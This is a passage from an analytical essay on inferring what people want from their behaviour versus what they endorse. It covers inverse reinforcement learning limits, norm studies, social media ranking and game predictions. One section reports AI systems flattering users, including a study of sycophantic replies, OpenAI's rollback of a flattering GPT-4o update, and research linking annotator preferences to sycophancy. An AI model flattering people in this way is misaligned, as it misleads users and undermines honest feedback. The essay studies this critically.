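The ambiguity can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy a machine follows, some possible human reward makes its regret (the value it loses compared with the best policy) at least half the largest regret possible.

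### Why more observation and simpler explanations don't help

Watching a person for longer would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in every situation, and more data can only bring a real observer closer to that knowledge.

More data resolves some other ambiguities in IRL. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an entropy-regularised agent's reward, up to a constant, by seeing it pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. This works because the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Without that knowledge, a reasonable pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour as its negative in every environment, so observing the agent in more environments cannot distinguish them.

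Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which reward she was pursuing, if we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that assumes people act sensibly once they know the facts.

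Another natural reply is that the friend who hates everything he does is a contrived explanation, and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
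2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does". So the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them close to the minimum.
3. Turning a pair into its negative takes only two minus signs. So a reasonable pair and its negative are about equally complex.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages in which these basic operations are short. They also conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex than degenerate ones, because a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. The third step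 doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, an observer who relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the approach work. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because each degenerate pair has at least one trivial component.

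The observer therefore needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that nobody can deduce from observations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare this with Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Boltzmann rationality and models with hyperbolic discounting are both normative assumptions.

Everyday assumptions about what people want are easy to overlook. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, mention the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Other assumptions concern conflicts within a person, for example that moral values matter more than tastes, or that an idealised version of someone's preferences should leave out her unconscious prejudices.

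Gorman and Armstrong also simulate video recommenders that differ in how much information they have about users and in what they maximise. Each recommender chooses one video a day for each of 150 users. Whether a user watches to the end depends on how well the video suits his preferences and exploits his weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When a recommender with complete information about the users maximised completed videos, they finished about 77% of the time but were worse off than if they had done something else (an average value of −2.4). When a recommender chose what best suited their preferences, they finished only 46% of the time, with an average value of about +3. The simulation shows that a system can predict behaviour perfectly and still serve people badly, but it can't show how common this is, because it assumes that weaknesses contribute nothing to a user's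 welfare.

### Modelling the mistakes

If an observer knows someone's biases, those biases can help reveal what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases by altering the Bellman update, the step in which a planner computes the value of a situation from the rewards and situations that follow it. For example, replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality, and exaggerating the probability of good outcomes gives optimism. They gave the observer the correct model of each bias and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward.

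In small random environments, every type of bias tested, except one modelled on loss aversion, had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. A driving task illustrates why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards tested, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one she had (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so her behaviour revealed 0.696 units, half the possible total.

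These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the simulated people were biased and the observer treated them as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. So a rough understanding of why friends flatter could help a lot in inferring what they want.

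Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has direct access to real people's rewards. To test the method on people, experimenters would need to know what their subjects wanted, which would require their own assumptions about the subjects' biases. Even knowing the bias isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that for people who discount hyperbolically, among others, IRL generally can't recover enough of the reward to determine the best policy for them.

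Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They accepted the impossibility result and added two assumptions to get around it. The first is that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The second is either that the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the version that assumes the person is close to optimal, they first trained a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour.

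Researchers tested ways of inferring rewards from the behaviour of twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around grids. They measured the percentage of the maximum reward that planning with the inferred reward would earn. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards gave 89.5% on average, and starting from an optimal planner gave 86.4%. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect optimality gave 67.0%. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the second method's result fell to 2.6%.

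That last version still predicted behaviour well. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of the actions on new grids, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. A method with an exact planner predicted only 25.7% of the actions but recovered 98.1% of the reward. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, so low accuracy means little. The high accuracy matters more, because anyone who chose the method that best predicted this agent would have got one that learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Developers choose language models in a similar way, largely by how well they predict text.

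In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person only imitates her, mistakes included, so the usual method of making a model more accurate is not enough. To do better than she does, a system needs a separate account of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano doubts that this is any easier to write than a complete model of her behaviour.

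He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. They seem to work there because we already know roughly what a mistake looks like. A taxi driver who takes a dead-end street has made a mistake, but it's much less clear whether a friend who says "It's wonderful" has made one.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

If no model of people is exactly right, it matters how fast the errors grow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, let $f$ be the observer's model of how rewards lead to behaviour and $g$ the true relationship. The core of their definition is that $f$ tolerates the error up to $\epsilon$ if

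$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon$$

$R_2$ is the person's real reward, and $R_1$ is the reward the observer infers from the person's behaviour. The main distance measure, $d$, is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

When the model is exactly right, Boltzmann rationality and the entropy-regularised version that Li and colleagues use both recover the true ranking of policies. Some errors also leave the ranking unchanged. For example, an observer who gets $\alpha$ wrong infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor. In general, though, Skalse and Abate find that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in IRL.

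Suppose that people choose flattery over honesty 50.5% of the time when someone is watching and 49.5% of the time otherwise. Their behaviour barely changes, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that they prefer flattery in the first case and honesty in the second. When one reply is much more common than another, a small disturbance won't reverse the inferred order, but a systematic bias could, and a bias towards flattery is plausible.

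An observer can also avoid choosing a single explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the world models that fit an AI system's behaviour, and examines what the system might do in new situations given that uncertainty. A world model here includes both the reward and how the environment works. Applied to what people want, this approach would often produce a range of rewards that includes both "prefers flattery" and "prefers honesty". That range would reflect the evidence accurately, but developers can't train a model on rewards that conflict with each other.

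### A corpus has many authors

So far the observer has watched one person. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a single "collective utility function" to 25 taxi drivers, which seems reasonable, since taxi drivers presumably agree that slow roads are bad. The people who wrote a corpus agree about much less, and the model's probabilities combine all of their writing.

Suppose that authors choose between two replies, X and Y. X might include a joke that most authors mildly enjoy and the others find painful. In this invented example, 70% of authors choose X with probability 0.75, and the other 30% choose Y with probability 0.99. Assume also that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with $\alpha=1$, so that the log-odds of a person choosing X over Y equal that person's reward for X minus their reward for Y.

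| | Probability of X | Log-odds of X |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70%) | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Minority (30%) | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| Corpus | 0.528 | 0.11 |
| Average of the authors' log-odds | | −0.61 |

The corpus probability is $0.7\times0.75+0.3\times0.01=0.528$, so response likelihood favours X. The average strength of preference, measured in log-odds, is $0.7\times1.10-0.3\times4.60\approx-0.61$, which favours Y. Nobody makes a systematic mistake here, and the model fits the corpus perfectly. The two measures disagree because a corpus averages probabilities, which can't go below zero. If the minority disliked X even more and chose Y 99.99% of the time, the corpus probability would fall only from 0.528 to 0.525, while the average log-odds would fall to about −2.0.

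The average of −0.61 is meaningful only if preference strengths are comparable between people. Behaviour can't show that they are, because multiplying a person's rewards and her $\alpha$ by the same number leaves her choices unchanged. If the minority's $\alpha$ were 0.25 instead of 1, their reward gap would be −1.15 instead of −4.60, and the average would be +0.42, in favour of X. A consistent choice also need not reflect a strong preference, since a newspaper's writers may choose one spelling 99% of the time because of the house style, without caring about it.

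A single number for "what people prefer" also depends on how much each group writes and on the prompt. If each member of the minority wrote twice as much as each member of the majority, the probability of X would fall to 0.41 and response likelihood would favour Y, although nobody's opinion had changed. When the prompt contains clues about who is writing, a good model gives more weight to people of that kind. With clear enough clues, it would give X a probability of 0.75 or 0.01, depending on which group they indicated.

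The corpus figure isn't an accurate vote count either, although 70% of the authors do prefer X. If that majority chose X with probability 0.65 instead of 0.75, they would still prefer it, but its corpus probability would be 0.458, so Y would be more likely than X. Whether to count how many people prefer each option or weigh how strongly they prefer it is another normative question, which we can't answer from the frequencies.

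### Can written approval supply the missing assumption?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result is a reason to despair. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. The corpus contains many of these judgements, alongside the behaviour being judged.

Gorman and Armstrong compare learning human values to semi-supervised learning, in which a system gets a few labelled examples along with much unlabelled data. In their comparison, the labels are normative assumptions, and they think a complete list of these would be far too complex to write by hand. Written verdicts are a promising source because they could provide many of these assumptions. If a smoker writes that she wishes she could quit, an observer has a reason to treat her smoking as a failure of planning. Shah and colleagues' method of learning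 from tasks with known rewards suggests that verdicts on some situations could also help identify the biases people show in others.

Gorman and Armstrong also describe a real experiment that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. Some clicks came from users who were struggling to find what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made them struggle more. People's ratings corrected this mistaken reading of their clicks.

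The main objection is that writing a verdict is also behaviour. Christiano's imaginary table already includes everything a person would say, and he still considers the problem unsolved. Theorem 1 applies to verdicts too. A person who writes "kind honesty is better" may believe it, may want to look principled, or may in theory have an anti-rational planner that makes her write the opposite of what she thinks. To use her verdict, an observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they write when they judge. The observer can't get that assumption from the text, however much of it there is and however well a model predicts it.

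The assumption behind relying on verdicts is still more plausible than the one behind response likelihood, at least for a case like the poem. Treating frequent replies as preferred ones requires assuming that people mostly do what they endorse. Relying on verdicts requires assuming only that people can recognise what they endorse and are willing to write it down, even if, like the smoker, they often fail to do it.

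People's verdicts about behaviour and values are unstable, according to evidence cited by Armstrong and Mindermann. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. The order of the questions affected what people said about their own values. The verdicts in a corpus also come from many people, and those who write reviews and advice columns may not judge as others do.

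Some changes in people's verdicts are more informative than others. A change caused by the order of the questions is probably noise, whereas a change of mind after hearing a good argument is part of what considered approval means. A corpus sometimes shows that a person reached a verdict after reflection, as when someone writes that she used to praise all her friends' poems and now thinks she was wrong to. An observer could give such verdicts more weight. But most written verdicts come without this history, so an observer can't tell whether the author thought for a year or for a few seconds.

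## Studies of people whose common choices differ from what they endorse

Researchers have found that what people do differs from what they endorse in car parks, on social media and in labelling tasks, though the size of the gap varies a lot. If the two almost always matched, it would hardly matter which one a reward was based on.

### Litter and money

In the experiments behind their distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms, Cialdini and colleagues studied littering because earlier research had found that most people disapprove of it. In a hospital car park with no bins, they left a handbill on every windscreen, so each of 139 drivers had to take it home or drop it. The floor was clean for some drivers, and the researchers had covered it with rubbish for others. Of the drivers, 11% littered when the floor was clean and 41% when it was dirty. The figures were 6% and 54% when a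 passer-by working for the researchers had just dropped a handbill, which drew attention to the floor.

These drivers presumably disapproved of littering about equally, since the researchers had changed only the surroundings. But an observer who inferred values from their behaviour would conclude in one case that nearly everyone objects to littering and in the other that most people don't mind.

One day the wind blew the rubbish into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and almost nobody littered. This gave the researchers the idea for their next experiment, which compared scattered rubbish with the same rubbish swept into three piles, a sign that somebody objected to it. After the passer-by dropped a handbill, 45% of people littered among the scattered rubbish and 18% near the piles. When the passer-by only walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%, so the sign of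 disapproval made little difference unless something drew attention to it.

An observer judged whether each driver had noticed the passer-by drop the handbill, but Cialdini and colleagues couldn't check what this made the drivers think about, so their explanation is partly a guess. Their finding that a single piece of litter can reduce littering is also in doubt. In a college dormitory, one watermelon rind on a clean floor reduced littering from 10.7% to 3.6%, supposedly by making people notice how clean the floor was. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to add more. The effect of disapproval seems more general, since in the follow-up experiments of *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, reminding people that others disapprove of littering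 reduced it in both clean and dirty places.

*Do the Right Thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) tested whether people follow what they expect others to do or what they expect others to think right. It used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. Bicchieri and Xiao separately varied whether players expected others to act selfishly or fairly and whether they expected others to consider selfishness or fairness right. When the two expectations conflicted, players' choices followed what they expected others to do. After controlling for that expectation, the study found no significant effect of beliefs about what others thought right.

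This makes the frequencies in a corpus harder to interpret. If people copy what they think is common, a behaviour can stay common even if nobody likes it much. Each of the poet's friends may flatter her because he assumes that all the others do.

People seem to know that a group's behaviour is incomplete evidence of its norms. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people about scenes such as a diner leaving a tray on a restaurant table. When participants saw the diner walk away, they thought it less likely that people there were supposed to return their trays. When they then saw a bystander ask the diner to return it, they thought it more likely. An observer who only counted abandoned trays would miss the bystander's request, and a reward based on response likelihood would similarly miss a rebuke that comes after the response.

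Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that records how often people do something separately from whether it is permissible, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and forbidden. People don't always separate the two. Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of what is normal mixes the average with the ideal.

### What people click on and what they ask for

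Social media platforms have a version of the same problem, because they usually choose posts by predicting what users will click on, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

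The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the ratings), and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users still rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06. They preferred the latest tweets only when the tweets were political, by 0.18. These differences are small, but Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

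Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed had much less hostility and no extra tweets from the user's own side. But the researchers added this tie-breaking rule, and users hadn't asked for it.

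This feed was a simulation with only about twenty tweets to choose from, and no participant used it for as long as a month. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. In a later, longer experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Over two months, they analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less.

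Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could misread them. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest hopes that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive self (system 1) moves on to the next post whenever the last one appeals to it. The user can stop only when this self loses interest. A forward-looking self (system 2) then decides whether to continue, and it also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place.

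Suppose that a post is worth $\bar v$ on average to the forward-looking self and that the time could be spent elsewhere for a value of $W$. After each post, the forward-looking self remains interested with probability $q$, and the impulsive self carries the user onward with probability $p$. The expected benefit of a visit $S$ and its expected length $T$ are then

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

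as long as the benefit isn't negative, in which case the user stays away. The second term in each formula comes from the posts that the user goes on viewing after the forward-looking self has had enough. With $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=1$, the formulas give:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
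| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of posts viewed can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. This holds even in their example where content that is harder to put down is also better.

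The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on counting only the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An observer who accepts this assumption can learn more about the person's preferences from some behaviour than from the rest. For example, the forward-looking self makes the decision to open the app in the morning but probably doesn't choose to watch the fortieth video.

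### Asking for facts and asking for judgements

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, researchers can ask people for their judgements, but the answers depend on the question. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes of conduct covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and had 20 people label each item in each of two ways.

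One group saw no code and said only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the features. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically the two procedures should agree, because an item breaks the code if it has any of the features and not otherwise.

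People who judged violations directly found fewer than the other group did, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. They were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of all meals and for 63.3% of the meals whose features people disputed. Telling the other group what the labels were about (for example, whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome") didn't remove the difference.

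Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the factual labels reproduced the gap, finding more violations than people did when judging directly. The loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had thrown away 50 to 95% of their training data. For comments, switching to labels from direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

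A developer who wants a verdict on "It's wonderful" could make the same mistake. She might ask people whether the reply is true, apply the rule that friends shouldn't say false things, and conclude that they condemn it. But the same people might well forgive the friend if she asked them directly whether he did wrong. A verdict probability based on "Is this reply honest?" has the same weakness if the developer treats honesty as approval.

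However, the experiment doesn't measure considered approval, because participants applied codes that the researchers had invented and nobody asked them whether the codes were good. A person can correctly judge that a dog breaks the building's rule and still think the rule is silly.

### Flattering replies from AI systems

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people react when an AI system takes their side. They ran two experiments with 1,604 people, and in one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

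Cantarero and Białek's participants, by contrast, preferred the truthful person as a source of feedback. The two results are compatible, because choosing an adviser in general is different from rating a reply about one's own quarrel. A person may want honest advice but fail to notice that a reply isn't honest, especially when it agrees with her. The experiments don't show what participants would have said about the flattering replies a month later, or after hearing from the other person in the quarrel. The drop in willingness to make amends is a reason to suspect some would have changed their minds.

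Developers have met this problem outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that users who tried the update in early tests had seemed to like it.

### What would count as endorsement

Milli and colleagues treat a survey answer as the more reflective signal, and Kleinberg and colleagues favor the preferences of the forward-looking self. Philosophers and economists define endorsement more exactly, and each definition would lead a researcher to ask the poet's friend a different question.

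In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. A researcher using Frankfurt's account would ask the friend whether he wants his urge to please the poet to determine what he says. He might say yes because he wants to be someone who puts kindness first, in which case he would fully endorse his flattery. A common objection is that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire. If the friend wishes to be more candid because his father mocked soft-hearted people, it isn't obvious why that wish should have more authority than his urge to be kind.

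John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches when her principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together, after she has revised whichever she was less sure of. To measure this, a researcher would collect the friend's verdicts on many cases and the principles he accepts, show him where they conflict and let him change either. He might begin with "never lie to a friend", consider the case of the poem read at a funeral, and end with a principle that makes an exception for it. The researcher would use the verdict he settles on, so a single survey answer is at best a starting point. The procedure is slow, and people who start from different judgements may settle in different places.

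Informed-preference accounts are based on what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts. In Peter Railton's account, from the 1980s, the standard is what a fully informed version of her would want for her as she actually is. Nobody can be fully informed, but an experimenter could approximate this by telling the friend what became of several poets who got flattery and several who got criticism, and then asking him again. If his answer changed, the new one would count. This test could give a different result from Frankfurt's, because a man who is wholeheartedly kind may not know that his kindness is holding the poet back.

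Economists have usually started from choices and asked when to distrust them. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues list five conditions under which a choice is less likely to show what is good for the chooser: she accepted a default, the options were complicated, she had little experience of them, someone was marketing them to her, or the costs and benefits came at different times. The friend's flattery meets at least the last condition, because he avoids an awkward moment now and the poet's work suffers later. Beshears and colleagues suggest looking instead at choices people make actively or after long experience, and at what people say they want.

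In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count one option as better for a person, roughly, only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. This lets them avoid deciding which self is the real one. If the friend flatters face to face but is candid by email, neither reply counts as better for him. They also let an analyst discard choices a person made while misunderstanding her options.

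In the dictator game, this rule would often give no answer. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and the dictator could give away up to $5. About 70% gave something, and $2.50 was a popular amount. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the recipient, only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice. Some people evidently choose to give when they can only give or keep, but choose to keep when they can also take. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, such a person's choices don't rank giving against keeping. That may describe her accurately, but a developer couldn't derive a reward from it.

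### Can people be trusted about their own ideals?

All the accounts that rely on asking people questions face the objection that what people say is unreliable evidence of what they value. Milli and colleagues report that economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because what people say may not predict what they do and may be shaped by what they think the researcher wants to hear. A man who praises honesty but flatters everyone he meets may care about honesty less than he says.

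Experiments support this suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* cites Daniel Batson's work on what he called "moral hypocrisy". In his best-known experiments, participants divided an attractive task and a dull one between themselves and a stranger. Many agreed that tossing a coin would be the fairest way. Some did toss one, but they gave themselves the attractive task far more often than a fair coin would. They seem to have wanted to look fair, perhaps even to themselves, without giving up the attractive task.

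But choices can be insincere too. Capraro and colleagues also describe experiments in which some dictators who would have shared their money paid $1 to avoid playing. In the ordinary game, they probably shared more because they were uncomfortable refusing than because they wanted the other person to have the money. The poet's friend may feel similar pressure when the poet is standing in front of him. He would feel less in an anonymous survey about friendship, so his answer there may be more honest than what he tells her.

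Milli's results also count against the idea that people merely recite respectable ideals. Participants rejected hostility to their own side but kept much of the hostility to the other. If they had been trying to impress the researchers, they would probably have rejected hostile political tweets in general. This suggests that their answers were fairly sincere, though it also shows that a sincere preference can be bad by other people's standards.

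Failing to live up to an ideal doesn't prove that the ideal is fake. Someone who keeps smoking may still pay for a course to help her stop, and that choice supports her claim that she wants to quit. Such evidence is the best answer to the objection that stated ideals are fake, because it doesn't rely on words or habits alone. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people induced to give up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier. Similar evidence about replies to poets would be harder to collect, but an experimenter could let poets choose in advance, for a small fee, between a candid reader and a flattering one.

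### What an annotator's choice measures

Annotator preference is neither common behaviour nor endorsement. An annotator chooses which reply to reward and doesn't write it herself, so her choices don't record how people commonly reply. She may be more candid than the poet's friends, since she will never meet the poet. She may also pick a reply that no ordinary person would write, such as a page of tidy advice in response to a one-line question.

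An annotator's choice also falls short of considered approval. She does choose actively, which Beshears and colleagues would take as a sign that her choice reflects what she endorses. But the options may be complicated, she may have little experience of the subject, and a confident tone can sway her much as marketing does. Any harm from a bad answer comes later and to someone else. Reflective equilibrium also requires that she be able to revise her principles, and she usually gets no chance to do so.

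What an annotator's choices show also depends on the developer's instructions. If the developer asks which response is more accurate or more polite, the annotator reports facts about the responses, and Balagopalan's experiment suggests that her answers may differ from a direct judgement of which response the system should have given. If the developer sets detailed rules, the annotator's choices show how she applies the developer's standards, which she may not share.

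Annotators' choices also show some of the bias towards flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed an existing set of human preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Agreeing with someone is often right, so this doesn't prove that any single choice was wrong. But the researchers also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

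Developers could bring these labels closer to considered approval by asking annotators directly whether a response was the right one to give, showing them what happened to the person who received it, and asking again a week later. Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend collecting several labels for each item, since people disagree even about apparently factual features. All this would cost more, and low cost is much of the appeal of imitation-derived rewards.

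Researchers usually evaluate such a reward by comparing it with annotators' choices, because those are the data they have. High agreement shows that the reward can replace the annotators. It could arise because both select replies that people would endorse on reflection, or because flattery, such as calling someone's poem wonderful, is common in the corpus and popular with annotators.

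## Comparing model probabilities with human choices and ideals

Researchers can compare a model with people's real decisions instead of with annotators. If the model's probabilities describe how people act, they should predict those decisions, but if the model has also learned what people think is right, its probabilities might shift towards that ideal. There is some evidence for both patterns, but the evidence for the second is harder to interpret.

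### Predicting moves in games

The largest comparison is by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They took 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, and used them to predict 10,050 human decisions in four families of games:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round.
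- In persuasion, a seller recommends a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it, twenty times over. The seller profits from every sale, even of a bad product, and so has a reason to lie.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and either can walk away.
- The fourth family consists of two classic games, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which.

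Participants played against language models or strategies derived from one. Those in the first three families saw only a human name for their opponent, while those in the fourth knew they might be playing a machine.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the game so far, then an unfinished line of code whose next word had to be the decision. They took the probabilities of the possible words and rescaled them to add up to one. If a model gave "accept" 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, its prediction was a 75% chance of acceptance. They then correlated these predictions with what the players did. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. In each pair, they counted the model with the higher correlation as the winner.

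They also tried two simpler settings, matrix games played only once and choices between two lotteries. In both, they correlated the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

| Setting | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
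| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in multi-round games. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 in one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries.

The first score leaves out about half of the 480 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. With every pair included, base models still won 380 to 100. The reported significance levels are probably overstated, because they were calculated as if the 120 pairs were independent, and 32 of them come from the Qwen family.

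Base models won whether the prompts were plain text or used a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. They won 5.0 to 1 when both models in a pair got plain text, which could have put post-trained models at a disadvantage because they expect the template. They won 5.3 to 1 when both got the template, which base models had never trained on. Rewording the instructions also made little difference. Ten wordings gave usable results in bargaining and negotiation, including ones that asked the model to predict what a participant had decided or to play a selfish person, and base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons that used them. However, base models needed the prompt to end with the unfinished line of code. With looser endings such as "Answer:", the share of probability they gave to decision words fell from about 90% to below 10%.

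A model can also win a comparison without predicting well. No model in the bargaining, persuasion or negotiation pairs reached a correlation of 0.5, and only four pairs in the repeated matrix games included one that did. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions, and the post-trained version scored −0.03. Even a perfect model of the players would fall short of 1 by some unknown amount, because people respond to the same offer in different ways.

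### Is the difference a bias towards what people approve of?

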